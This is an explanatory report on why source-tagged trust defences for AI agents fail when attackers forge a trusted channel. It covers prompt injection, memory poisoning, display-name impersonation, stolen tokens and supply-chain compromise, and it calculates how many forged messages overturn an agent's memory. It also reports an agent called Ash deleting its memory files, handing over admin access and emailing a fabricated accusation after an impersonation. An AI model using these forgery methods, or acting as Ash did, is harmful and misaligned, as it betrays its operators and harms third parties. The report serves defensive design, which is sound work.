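# Forged Trusted Channels: Where Source-Based Trust Fails in AI Agents

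## What source-tagged trust is and what it takes for granted

Source-tagged trust is a way to protect AI agents from hostile text by recording where each piece of text came from. That record, rather than the wording, determines how far the agent may believe the text or act on it. Methods of this kind are called provenance defences. The principle is decades older than language models. It relies on the record being correct, so it fails when an attacker can get text to the agent under a trusted sender's label.

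### Agents and two ways to attack them

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as something that keeps an internal state, takes in inputs and tool replies, forms intentions and issues actions, which the host system permits or denies. In practice, an agent is a language model inside an ordinary program. The program gives the model a user's request, along with web pages, emails or notes from earlier sessions. The model picks the next step, and the program carries it out by calling a tool, a function that can send a message, edit a file or move money. A channel is any route by which content reaches the agent, such as the user's prompt, a tool's reply, a web page, another agent's message or the stored memory.

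The model receives all of this as text, and prompt injection exploits that. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines the attack as hiding instructions in content the agent will read, which the model may then follow as if the user had given them. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a public case on the code-hosting site GitHub. An attacker filed what looked like an ordinary bug report, a user asked an agent to deal with it, and the agent copied information from private repositories into a public one. Whether a text is an injection depends on what the user asked for as well as its wording. If a document contains the sentence "send the completed report to the address below", a user who asked for a summary expects the agent to report that sentence, while a user who asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions expects it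 to obey.

Memory poisoning targets the notes an agent keeps between sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that an injected prompt must reach the model every time the attack is meant to work, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write. The paper tested attacks on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the same model. On average, the attacker's instruction ended up in memory in 34% of OpenClaw cases and 67% of HERMES cases. When it did, it influenced a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in HERMES. HERMES writes notes more freely and loads them into every new session, which helps with long tasks but also makes it easier to poison.

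### A purchasing agent

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers, and the agent must decide which bank account to use for an invoice that is due. The supplier's real account is A, but an attacker wants the money sent to account B. Four channels carry information relevant to the choice, and the company's operator has given each a source tag and a trust rating between 0 and 1. The numbers are invented for illustration.

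| Channel | Source tag | Trust rating | What content with this tag may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's messages | owner | 0.95 | set the task and authorise a payment |
| Internal supplier registry | registry | 0.9 | supply the account number for a payment |
| Email from the supplier's address | supplier-email | 0.6 | inform the agent, or prompt a question to the owner |
| Web pages | web | 0.2 | inform the agent |

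Now an email arrives from the supplier's address with the news that the supplier has changed banks and wants payment to account B.

1. The mail connector, which is plain code and not a language model, attaches the tag "supplier-email". It goes by the route the message took and ignores the body.
2. The policy table turns that tag into a rating of 0.6.
3. If the agent keeps a probability for each possible account, the message moves some of that probability towards B, and a higher rating would move more. This is reliability weighting.
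4. If the model then proposes to pay B, an action gate, meaning a check outside the model that permits or refuses tool calls, looks up where the account number came from. It finds only "supplier-email", refuses the payment and asks the owner.

A designer can use the rating at either of the last two steps, to limit what the agent believes or what it does. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) applies it to belief through a memory called Nous, which stores a probability distribution for each fact and weights every new observation by its source. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) restricts actions instead, so that content from the user or a trusted tool may drive an action, the agent's own notes may only inform one, and outside content has no authority. Shi and colleagues propose a graded version, in which the system divides trust in the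 agent's beliefs and intentions by the risk of the action and uses the ratio to decide whether to run, query or block it.

If the same sentence about account B had come from the registry instead, word for word, the same gate would have allowed the payment.

### Biba's integrity rule

The rule behind the gate is that low-trust data may not authorise high-trust acts. It goes back to K. J. Biba's work for the US Air Force, in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Military computer security had until then concentrated on who may read secrets. Biba asked who may change things, and gave every program s and every file o an integrity level, written il(s) and il(o). Under the strictest of the report's policies:

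- s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o);
- s may modify o only if il(o) ≤ il(s).

Together, the two rules keep information in a low-integrity file from reaching a high-integrity one, however many programs handle it. A program's level must be at or below that of any file it reads, and any file it writes must be at or below the program's level, so the information's level can only stay the same or fall. If a web page is at the bottom level and a payment order is at the top, information from the page can't reach the order.

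Taken literally, the first condition would forbid the purchasing agent to open a web page. Biba's milder variant, the low-water mark, allows the reading but then lowers the program's level to that of what it read, if that is lower than its own: min(il(s), il(o)). After browsing, the agent may therefore no longer make payments. MITRE already called this behaviour "rather disagreeable", because a program can lock itself out of files it needs and regain access only by restarting.

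Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, read most current agent defences as versions of Biba's scheme in which information can move to a higher trust level only through endorsement from a trusted channel. These defences usually have only two levels, trusted and untrusted, as in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Anything derived from both counts as untrusted, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) spells out. *Flowsh* (2026) states the resulting policy for agents, which is to permit an action only if the model's decision rests exclusively on trusted inputs.

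Some designers avoid the lock-out by keeping untrusted text away from the model that does the planning. Others, including Louck, track individual values instead of downgrading the whole agent. The purchasing agent can then read the web and still pay account A, as long as the account number came from the registry.

### Why designers stopped judging the wording

The obvious alternative to trusting text by its source is to inspect it and discard whatever looks malicious. Database engineers faced a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. Narisetty and colleagues recount that the solution was to fix the structure of a query before inserting the user's input, rather than to improve detection. The database could then never parse that input as a command. Natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data in this way, so the boundary has to come from outside the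 model.

Content-based defences have a poor record. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Memory poisoning is even harder to detect, because the hostile text can look like a routine fact. Dash and colleagues found that PromptArmor, a detector built on a large language model, caught 84% of poisoning attempts that contained recognisable attack patterns but only 42.5% of those that read as ordinary content.

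Singh tested a component of Nous that estimated reliability from phrasing, so that "maybe" lowered the score and "confirmed" raised it. False statements in an authoritative style scored 0.96 on average, against 0.25 for hedged ones. Singh wrote both the false statements and the scoring component, and says the test does not prove that any particular product is vulnerable. But the argument hardly depends on the experiment, because whoever writes the text controls the tone. Singh's remedy is to score the source and the content separately and use the lower score as the message's reliability. Confident wording then cannot raise a web page's reliability above its source score, though hesitant wording can still lower the reliability of a message from the registry.

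By contrast, the surrounding program usually already knows the source. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) labels every token (a word or word fragment) with one of four origins: the operator's instructions, the assistant's own earlier output, the user's input, or outside content. The application can do this without understanding the text, because it only has to track which channel the text came through. On this account, an attacker who writes the content does not control its tag.

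### The correct-label assumption

The whole design depends on that last clause, the assumption that every item's first source tag is true. This report calls it the correct-label assumption. Louck's experiments give an idea of how much the defence depends on the tag. No attack led to a harmful action with the full defence running, but when the link between origin and authority was switched off, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence at all, between 22% and 44% of the time depending on how the attacker disguised them.

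Published designs state the assumption openly, often as a numbered item. Louck's "Assumption A1" is that a monitor assigns the true origin from an authenticated channel, and Louck says every guarantee in the paper depends on it. Singh writes that the trust levels come from an oracle, an idealised component that is always right. Dash and colleagues assume the attacker cannot impersonate the user, and Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker does not control how the application assigns origins. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* treats the user, the planning model and the tools' code as trusted. Biba's 1977 report has the same condition, because the strict policy protects only to the extent that someone has assigned the integrity levels properly.

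*PerMIT* (2026), a design for securing agent memory, gives perhaps the clearest version of this argument. It labels each block of text by its channel alone, never by its bytes, and concludes that "the attacker cannot change any label." This holds only if the attacker cannot choose the channel. An attacker cannot relabel a web page, but one with write access to the registry does not need to, because they can choose the channel instead.

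None of this is a fault in the proofs, since every security proof needs premises and it is much better to state them than to hide them. But it leaves the hard part, assigning the first label, to whoever deploys the system. Narisetty and colleagues found that every system they surveyed under-specified the rules for doing this. In one of their everyday examples, a user pastes a stranger's text into the prompt, and it arrives tagged as the user's own words. In another, a developer forgets to label an input, and in one deployed system a missing label defaults to trusted.

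### Genuine, honest, true

A correct tag establishes that the sender is genuine, but not that the sender is honest or that the statement is true. Suppose the email about account B is correctly tagged and came from the supplier's clerk. The clerk may be taking part in a fraud, or may be honest but have mistyped a digit.

*Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of memory poisoning, points out that a source tag doesn't show whether a memory is true, since an untrusted memory may be accurate and an internal one may be wrong. This also makes tagging practical, because nobody has to know the facts to attach a tag. A tag doesn't show whether the source is honest either, which is the subject of *Standing, Not Truth* (2026). In its example, a user asks a coding agent to add a software package, the agent picks one from a public catalogue, and the attacker is a lawful publisher in that catalogue. The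 recorded origin is correct, so a check on origin passes.

Chang and colleagues account for this gap in their classification of prompt injections. The first of their nine dimensions is the source label, the trust status that the system's own policy gives to the source carrying the instruction. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox, and the system treats external mail as untrusted and internal mail as trusted. The system can therefore restrict what follows from a malicious instruction in an outsider's email, but those restrictions do not apply when someone inside the organisation sends the same instruction. Chang and colleagues stress that a trusted label does not make content benign or authorise every instruction in it; the user's task and the governing policy still set the limits.

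Tests have mostly left out cases like this second email. AgentDojo and IPIArena, two of the nine benchmarks that Chang and colleagues examined, do not specify whether the sources of their injected text are trusted, so a low attack success rate on either does not show how a defence would treat hostile text from a trusted sender. One of the six real-world cases in the same paper came through a trusted source. The attacker used characters invisible to human readers to hide instructions in a legitimate add-on that the user had accepted.

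### A forged claim and a forged channel

An attacker who wants the purchasing agent to pay account B can pretend to be someone else in two quite different ways.

The simplest way to fake a trusted source is to claim one in the text. The attacker sends an email from a free webmail account, signs it with the owner's name and writes that the owner has approved the payment. The purchasing agent's mail connector tags the message as outside mail, and the gate refuses the payment. In a forged claim like this one, the text names a trusted source but the system's own tag contradicts it. *ROPE* (2026), another provenance defence, relies on the fact that attackers can put any name in a message but can send it only from their own address.

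Provenance defences handle forged claims well. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (2026) tested agents on Android phones by planting a statement that the user had authorised the content. The model chose the attacker's target in all ten trials. Each time, the software outside the model recorded the untrusted app as the source, and its monitor relies on that record. The same rule also withheld all ten harmless messages for each model, because the agent had read untrusted content beforehand. Louck went further and simulated an attacker who knew the defence and wrote fake confirmations into untrusted text. None of the 4,032 attempts across this and two other styles of attack led to a harmful action.

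Source-tagged trust works only if the tag is kept outside the text. If the tag is only a line in the prompt that the model is supposed to respect, an attacker can write a similar line. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) measured how often Claude failed to refuse hostile messages that came with a strong source label. Forging the label raised the failure rate from 13% to 52%.

The other way is to gain use of a route the operator rates highly, by logging in to the supplier's mailbox, changing a row in the registry, or persuading the owner to paste a paragraph. This is a forged channel, where the attacker's content receives the tag of a trusted source. A dishonest employee writing from a real internal account is an edge case. The tag is accurate, but the hostile text gets the same rating, so the gate treats it the same way.

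With a forged channel, the text and the tag match. Account B comes out of the registry with a rating of 0.9, and the gate looks up its origin, finds "registry" and pays. Louck's threat model excludes this attack because it assumes the adversary cannot forge an item's origin. The result of zero out of 4,032 therefore does not cover this attack.

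## List who can speak through each trusted channel

A forged row in the supplier registry gets account B paid because the gate checks only for the tag "registry". Whether an attacker can plant such a row depends on facts the gate doesn't have, such as who can edit the registry, how they log in and which code attaches the tag. An operator should write down these facts for every channel before choosing any ratings.

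Narisetty and colleagues call the assignment of first labels the trusted computing base, meaning the part that everything else relies on and nothing else checks. They expect real deployments to fail on mundane details: which header of a message identifies the sender, which span of text a label covers, and which upstream agent sent a message. They say every system they surveyed under-specifies this step, but they support this with only a short passage and one example, so it is more an expert judgment than a measurement. Their own survey does illustrate the neglect, because it compares seven defences on eight points, including cost and type of gate, but not on how each assigns first labels.

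They also set out the threat model that is now standard in this literature. In it, the system prompt and the user's direct input are trusted, and everything else is untrusted, including tool results, files and stored memory. Under that rule the supplier registry is untrusted too, and the purchasing agent could pay only into accounts that the owner had typed in. An operator who rates the registry at 0.9 has therefore made an exception, and the reasons for it should be in the inventory.

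### Four questions for every channel

1. Who can put content into it? This includes programs as well as people, and anyone who can edit a document that the channel links to.
2. What proves their identity?
3. What assigns the tag, and which field does it read?
4. What happens when the tag is missing?

For the purchasing agent, a first attempt might look like this. The answers are invented, like the ratings.

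| Channel and rating | Who can put content into it | What proves their identity | What assigns the tag | If the tag is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's messages, 0.95 | The owner; anyone using the owner's open session; the author of any text the owner pastes | Login to the company chat | Chat connector, from the display name | The agent ignores the message |
| Supplier registry, 0.9 | Four clerks; two database administrators; a nightly import from the accounting system | Staff login; an access token for the import | Registry connector, with one tag for every row | The row counts as "registry" |
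| Supplier's email, 0.6 | The supplier's staff; anyone who gets into their mailbox | The mail server's check of the sending domain | Mail connector, from the message's route | The message counts as "web" |
| Web pages, 0.2 | Anyone | Nothing | Browser tool | The page counts as "web" |
| Agent's stored notes, no rating | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose text it reads | Nothing | Nothing | The note loads as the agent's own knowledge |

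The table shows three faults. The owner's tag depends on a display name, which users can usually change. The registry connector gives every row the same tag, so the nightly import is trusted as much as a clerk, although the operator was probably thinking of the clerks when choosing 0.9. The policy also left out the stored notes.

Notes are easy to overlook because no connector delivers them. Dash and colleagues list four ways that text enters an agent's long-term memory:

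- an input tells the agent outright to save something;
- a standing rule in the system prompt has the model keep whatever seems important;
- the agent condenses a session, because it has run out of room or the session is ending;
- the agent turns a completed task into a saved procedure.

In all but the first, the model decides what to keep. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where a stored entry came from, and later sessions treat the entry as trusted knowledge. Until the operator has such a mechanism, the notes should be rated no higher than the least trusted source the agent reads, which here is rated 0.2.

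### Five ways to get a trusted tag onto hostile content

| Method | What the attacker must control | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|
| Copied display name or look-alike service | An ordinary account, or an entry in an open catalogue | A different account number or publisher behind the familiar name |
| Stolen token or session | One secret | Entries in the genuine account's log, perhaps from unfamiliar software or addresses |
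| Compromised genuine source | Something upstream, such as a build system or a linked document | A correct record of origin, with irregularities only in the source's own history |
| Text that a trusted user pastes | Words the user will want to copy | A genuine message from the user, with no record of who wrote the words |
| Missing label that defaults to trusted | Any input that a developer forgot to label | None, unless the log shows that the system filled in the tag by default |

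Three of the five don't require the attacker to steal a password or exploit a bug. The attacker can instead copy a name, write text that someone will want to paste, or use an unlabelled input.

### A copied display name

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week trial in which twenty AI researchers tried to break agents that had email accounts, files, a command line and access to the chat service Discord. One researcher kept asking an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. This also failed, because a Discord user's ID stays the same when their display name changes, and Ash noticed the mismatch.

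The researcher next opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its own suspicions from there, and it judged who was speaking mainly by the display name and tone. It accepted an order to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, and handed over administrative access. In a later test with the same trick, Ash emailed its whole mailing list a fabricated accusation against someone.

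The check that passed compared names, which any user can choose. It should have compared user IDs, which Discord still supplied in the new channel. A copied name is only a forged claim if the operator's policy identifies users by ID, but it creates a forged channel if the policy relies on names. The purchasing agent's chat connector has this fault.

Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded, so the case shows that the weakness exists but not how often such attacks succeed. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, which works only on platforms that have such IDs. It also leaves the comparison to the model, which can get it wrong. In another test, an agent called Flux saw its own messages, correctly tagged with its own ID, and concluded that a second copy of itself had written them. It is safer for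 the connector to compare the IDs in ordinary code and pass only the resulting tag to the model.

Attackers can also set up fake services. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe two methods in *A Taxonomy of Attack Vectors and Defense Strategies for Agentic Supply Chain Runtime*. Language models sometimes invent plausible names for software packages, and the same invented names recur across models, so an attacker can register one before an agent requests it. An attacker can also write a tool's description to match common requests so closely that the agent picks it over the genuine tool. If a policy assigns the tag "registry" to any tool described as a supplier registry, a fake registry would get the same trust as the real one. The operator should tie the tag to one fixed service and not let the agent choose by description.

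### A valid token in the wrong hands

Programs log in to each other with access tokens, strings that let one service act in another on a customer's behalf without a password. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens. Drift is a Salesloft product that powers an AI chatbot on many corporate websites, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Customers had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept records of clients and support cases.

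*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of the investigation. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers exported large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. On 9 August they also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

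Salesforce had no flaw for the attackers to exploit. It checked that each token was valid, and each one was. But a valid token shows only that the holder has it, and Salesforce's customers were also relying on the holder being Drift. The attackers had taken the tokens months earlier, if *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, is right that they were inside Salesloft's development platform between March and June.

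The attackers deleted the records of their queries, but the system logs survived, so Larsen and colleagues could list the unfamiliar client software and the anonymising Tor network addresses behind the activity. Someone still had to look for these traces. Salesloft's first notice, on 20 August, asked customers to reconnect Drift and, as Krebs on Security points out, did not mention that anyone had stolen the tokens.

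The attackers in this case read data and are not known to have planted any. The case is still relevant to the purchasing agent because the nightly import also logs in with a token, and that token allows writing to the registry. Anyone who steals it can put account B into the registry, and the connector will tag the row correctly according to its rules.

### Genuine sources with hostile content

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 software packages from TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript tools, within about six minutes. The US National Vulnerability Database, in NVD's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail*, records that the uploads authenticated through TanStack's genuine publishing arrangement with npm, the public catalogue for such packages, and that nobody had altered the publishing script. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for recording how software was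 built, explains how the attacker got that far:

1. The attacker proposed a change to the project from outside. A misconfigured automatic check ran the proposed code with the project's own permissions.
2. That code planted files in a store that the project's release process would later reuse.
3. During the next release, the planted code read the release job's identity token out of the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

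Each package came with a valid signed statement that accurately named the builder, the repository and the release script, so even a customer who insisted on the expected builder would have accepted it. The checks identified the pipeline that had published the package but not whose code was running in that pipeline, which the customer needed to know. SLSA argues that a build platform meeting its third level, which requires isolated builds, would have stopped the second step. SLSA has an interest in making that claim, but its account of which checks passed does not depend on it.

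The signed statement did not record the telltale sign of the attack, which was that both release runs had failed. The project's own tests caught a problem, but only after the stolen token had been used. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have caught this within minutes, but customers' standard tools do not check whether a run failed. Cleanup took much longer. Grafana Labs, a software company that the attack reached the same day, had outside investigators searching its logs from 1 June. They found no evidence of tampering in the production code it delivers to users.

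In July 2025, an attack of the same type targeted an AI assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an attacker used a token with excessive permissions to add code to the assistant's public repository, and that the next official release automatically included it. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the added code contained a prompt directing the assistant to destroy data. Checking the release's origin could not protect users, because it was the official release from the official publisher. By luck, a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running. The incident was comparatively easy to trace because AWS could identify the affected version and publish its digital fingerprint.

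A source can also change after the agent has accepted it. In another of Shapira and colleagues' cases, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and save a link to it in its memory file. The researcher kept the right to edit the document, and later added special days on which agents should behave in particular ways and a list of banned members. Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server and passed the link on to other agents unprompted. The memory file was Ash's own, but it contained only a link to a document that an outsider controlled. The first question of the inventory therefore has to cover linked documents. If a registry entry refers the agent to the supplier's page for current bank details, the supplier's web editor can write to a channel rated 0.9.

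### Pasted text and missing labels

Narisetty and colleagues credit the pasting problem to Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022. Suppose the purchasing agent's owner copies the email about account B into the chat and adds "please deal with this". The email's text was rated 0.6 in the mailbox but is rated 0.95 in the chat. The login check correctly identified who sent the chat message, but it did not identify who wrote the pasted text.

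A message-level tag can't express this, because one message has two authors. To address the question of "which span", the chat program could tag pasted passages and attachments separately from typed words. This would sometimes treat the owner's own information as untrusted, for instance when the owner pastes an account number from their records and the agent asks for confirmation. It would also miss someone else's text that the owner retypes.

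Missing labels are a simpler problem. Narisetty and colleagues name FIDES, the system from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, as the one that trusts unlabelled input. If unlabelled content gets the lowest rating by default, a developer's oversight blocks a legitimate payment, someone complains and the developer fixes it. If it gets a high rating, everything appears to work until an attacker finds the gap. The registry connector in the inventory should therefore stop filling in "registry" for rows without a tag, and its log should show which tags it assigned and which came from a default, so that an investigator can later tell them apart.

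### How often identity is the property that fails

The cases above are a few that their victims or researchers chose to publish. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2026) covers a broader set of 75 publicly reported security incidents from 2014 to 2025 in which something passed a working check and still did harm. In the paper, Φ(A) is what a check establishes about an item A, and R(A) is what the receiving system needs to be true of A. A gap exists when Φ(A) does not guarantee R(A), written Φ(A) ⊭ R(A). With the Drift tokens, Φ(A) was "this token is valid" and R(A) included "Drift is using it".

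They sorted the gaps into four kinds. The identity gap, which concerns who is behind an item, was open in 64 of the 75 incidents (85.3%). The others concerned where the item can reach (62), what behaviour it causes (59) and whether an assertion still holds when the system relies on it (40). Each incident had exactly three of these gaps on average, so identity was very often one of the things that failed, but not necessarily the sole or main cause.

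Kim and colleagues gave an incident a label only if public sources supported three facts about the same boundary: an item crossed it, the receiver accepted the item after a check passed, and the attack depended on a property that the check had not established. The counts may therefore be too low for incidents with little public documentation. In the eleven incidents without an identity label, the attack did not depend on any claim about who was acting.

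The choice of incidents matters more than the rule. Kim and colleagues started with 81 candidates and dropped six in which the check was missing or broken, so the 85.3% covers only attacks that got past a working check. The boundary is also a little unclear, because memory-safety violations were among the grounds for exclusion, yet the paper lists memory corruption before login among eleven of the cases it kept. The paper relies on public reports, which make some gaps easier to see than others. The incidents come from operating systems, cloud services, business software, network equipment and software supply chains, so they show how the systems that feed agents fail but don't give a failure rate for agents themselves.

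The paper's worked example is probably more useful for an inventory than its percentages. In 2020, attackers logged in to the build system of the software company SolarWinds with valid credentials and altered a program before the company signed it. About 18,000 organisations installed the result, and customers who checked the signature found it genuine. Kim and colleagues place the identity gap at the first login. The customers' check came two steps later and only confirmed that SolarWinds had signed the file, so checking the signature more carefully would not have helped.

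The same problem applies to the purchasing agent's registry. Its connector can verify that a row came from the registry, but part of the registry comes from the accounting system, so the operator also has to ask the four questions about that system and whatever feeds it. If suppliers can update their own bank details through a web form that feeds the nightly import, an attacker needs only a supplier's password to write to a channel rated 0.9.

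## Calculate what one forged channel can change

An inventory shows who could put account B into the supplier registry. What they could do from there depends on how the agent uses the rating. If a gate allows payment to any account number from the registry, one forged row is enough. If the agent weighs messages against each other, the operator can calculate how many forged messages would reverse its belief. Five forged messages from another channel rated 0.9, or two from a channel rated 0.99, would outweigh four genuine messages rated 0.9.

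### Why a good forgery passes

A rule that uses only a message's text and tag must treat identical messages the same way, whoever sent them. If an attacker writes exactly the row that a clerk would have written, any such rule, however sophisticated, will block both rows or neither, and a better language model with the same inputs has the same limit.

Most forgeries are not perfect copies, so a designer needs a version of this argument that allows for some difference. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, uses one to study software that tries to spot AI-written essays, but the mathematics is general. Let P be the probability distribution of genuine messages and Q that of forged ones. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of messages. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same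 and 1 if no message could come from both. For any rule,

acceptance rate of forgeries ≥ acceptance rate of genuine messages − TV(P, Q).

The messages that a fixed rule accepts form one such set, so the two acceptance rates can't differ by more than the largest difference. The bound also holds for rules that make random choices.

Suppose the distance between genuine and forged change-of-bank notices is 0.05. If the company accepts 99% of the genuine notices, it will also accept at least 94% of the forged ones. If the two kinds were equally common, the formula in *Who Wrote This?* (2026) shows that even the best possible rule would misjudge 47.5% of all notices, and at a distance of zero it would do no better than a coin toss.

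The forged message has to be compared with genuine notices of a change. Most genuine messages about this supplier list account A, so a rule that rejected every other account would stop the forger each time, but it would also block the supplier's own notice if the supplier switched banks. The rule also relies on already knowing account A, which is information from outside the message.

The bound also explains why forged claims are much easier to stop than forged channels. The tags differ when a claim is forged, so the distance is close to 1. A forged channel leaves only the text, which the attacker writes, as a possible difference.

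Existing detectors do poorly even when the text contains an instruction. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), three prompt-injection detectors gave a politely worded injection hidden in an ordinary document scores of only 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. A better detector might catch that example, but it would find no instruction in a registry row that is normal except for whose account it names.

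The bound applies to a single message, and forgeries are easier to detect over a long series. Garland cites earlier work in which the number of samples needed for reliable detection grows in proportion to 1/TV². At a TV distance of 0.05, that is about 400 messages, more than an attacker who needs only one payment will send.

Two papers on agents offer similar theorems. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that if a model receives instructions and untrusted content in one stream and can separate them only by content, some hostile content will pass as an instruction "with non-zero probability". This is a weak claim, since one chance in a billion would satisfy it. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, argues that no deterministic filter that judges entries by content alone can guarantee any limit on memory poisoning. The theorem as stated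 is too broad, because a filter that rejected everything would be an exception. The proof concerns filters that admit entries for being relevant to the query. The distance bound is more useful to a designer than either theorem because it covers the exceptions and relates the forgeries they stop to the genuine messages they lose. A rule can stop more forgeries, but if they are close copies, it will lose genuine messages at nearly the same rate.

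### What has to come from outside the message

Protection against a forged channel therefore needs information that the attacker's message can't supply. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of provenance: the origin stated in the text, the text's position in the conversation format, and an origin established by something outside the text. If a policy gives extra weight to tool output but identifies tool output by its text alone, anyone who can write that text gets all of the extra weight.

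If the genuine sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message, and a checker outside the model recomputes that code, a forger without the key has almost no chance of producing a valid one. The distance between genuine and forged messages therefore rises to nearly 1.

*Authentication over Noisy Channels* (Lai, El Gamal and Poor, 2008) gives an older bound on how much a key can help. If a genuine message carries I bits of information about the shared key, an impersonator succeeds with probability at least 2^(−I). The bound is 1 when I is zero, so the impersonator always succeeds, and about one in a thousand when I is ten. These are minimums, and a bad design may give the attacker better odds. The bound also assumes that the attacker doesn't have the key, so it would not have applied to Drift's customers, whose attackers had stolen valid tokens.

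The outside information doesn't have to be a key. The company could phone the supplier on the number in the original contract, or compare the new account with a record in a system the attacker can't reach.

### How the Nous memory weighs a message

Suppose a message with reliability r names one of the n values that Singh's Nous memory holds for a fact, such as the supplier's bank account. The memory then updates its probabilities as follows:

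1. It multiplies the probability of the named value by r.
2. It multiplies the probability of every other value by (1 − r)/(n − 1).
3. It rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose accounts A and B each start at 0.5 and a registry message with r = 0.9 names A. The products are 0.45 for A and 0.05 for B, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. A second such message raises A to about 0.988.

The reliability r = min(provenance, content) is the lower of Singh's scores for source and wording. If wording alone set r, then with two possible values, the 0.96 for authoritative wording would multiply the odds of a claim by 24, while the 0.25 for hedged wording would divide them by 3. The source score limits r, so an attacker can't use authoritative wording to raise the multiplier beyond what that score allows.

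Singh tested this with a simulated flood of false messages. Four trusted messages first established the true value, and then an attacker sent 1 to 50 false ones through a channel rated 0.2. Each entry in the table is the percentage of 400 trials in which the attacker changed the memory's answer.

| How the memory decides | 1 false message | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest value | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
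| Keep the most frequent value | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Update by wording alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Update with the source rating as a ceiling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Singh gave the false messages the same source rating as the true ones, as a forged channel would, attacks again succeeded 100% of the time. The same happened when the false messages passed through a trusted tool. Singh concludes that the protection comes from the source rating, not the Bayesian arithmetic. Singh guarantees that the memory resists any number of false messages from a channel rated 0.5 or lower, but reports that it fails above about 0.55. These results come from a simulation in which an oracle assigned the ratings, so they test the arithmetic and not whether a real system would rate sources correctly.

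Another of Singh's tests shows that weighting messages can be worse than not weighting them if the trust signal is wrong. The test used 60 scenarios in five groups, and in one group the true statements were hedged and the false ones confident. Nous, which judged reliability by wording in this test, got none of that group right, while keeping the latest statement was right 42% of the time and keeping the most frequent one 50%. Singh included the group because the method should fail there. A forged channel has the same effect on a memory that rates messages by source, because the false messages get the high rating.

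### How many forged messages it takes

Singh gives the limits of 0.5 and 0.55 without deriving them, but they can be explained from the update rule. With two possible values, a message naming B multiplies the odds of B against A by r/(1 − r). Suppose the accounts start out equally likely and four genuine messages have named A. Singh doesn't state the rating of the trusted messages, so assume 0.9. Each one multiplies the odds of A by 9, which makes them 9⁴ = 6,561 to 1. The forger then needs the smallest whole number m for which

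(r/(1 − r))^m > 6,561.

| Rating of the forged channel | Each message multiplies the odds of B by | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | no number is enough |
| 0.5 | 1 | no number is enough |
| 0.51 | 1.04 | 220 |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 44 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 2 |

These counts are derived from Singh's formula and are not results of the paper, but they fit its findings. At 0.55 the attacker needs 44 messages, which is within the largest flood Singh tried, 50 messages. At 0.54 the attacker needs 55, which is just beyond it. So the limit of about 0.55 probably reflects the size of the flood, not a property of the memory. An operator who rated a channel 0.52 because the paper reports failure only above 0.55 would be relying on the attacker not to send 110 messages.

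In the purchasing agent's policy, the supplier's email has a rating of 0.6. Someone who gets into that mailbox would need to send 22 emails to overturn four registry messages, which a script can do in seconds.

If the genuine and forged messages come through the same channel, and its rating is above 0.5, the forger needs one more message than the genuine senders have sent. The rating cancels out, so this number is the same whether the operator chose 0.6 or 0.99. If a registry has confirmed account A only once, two forged messages for account B are enough to change the result to B.

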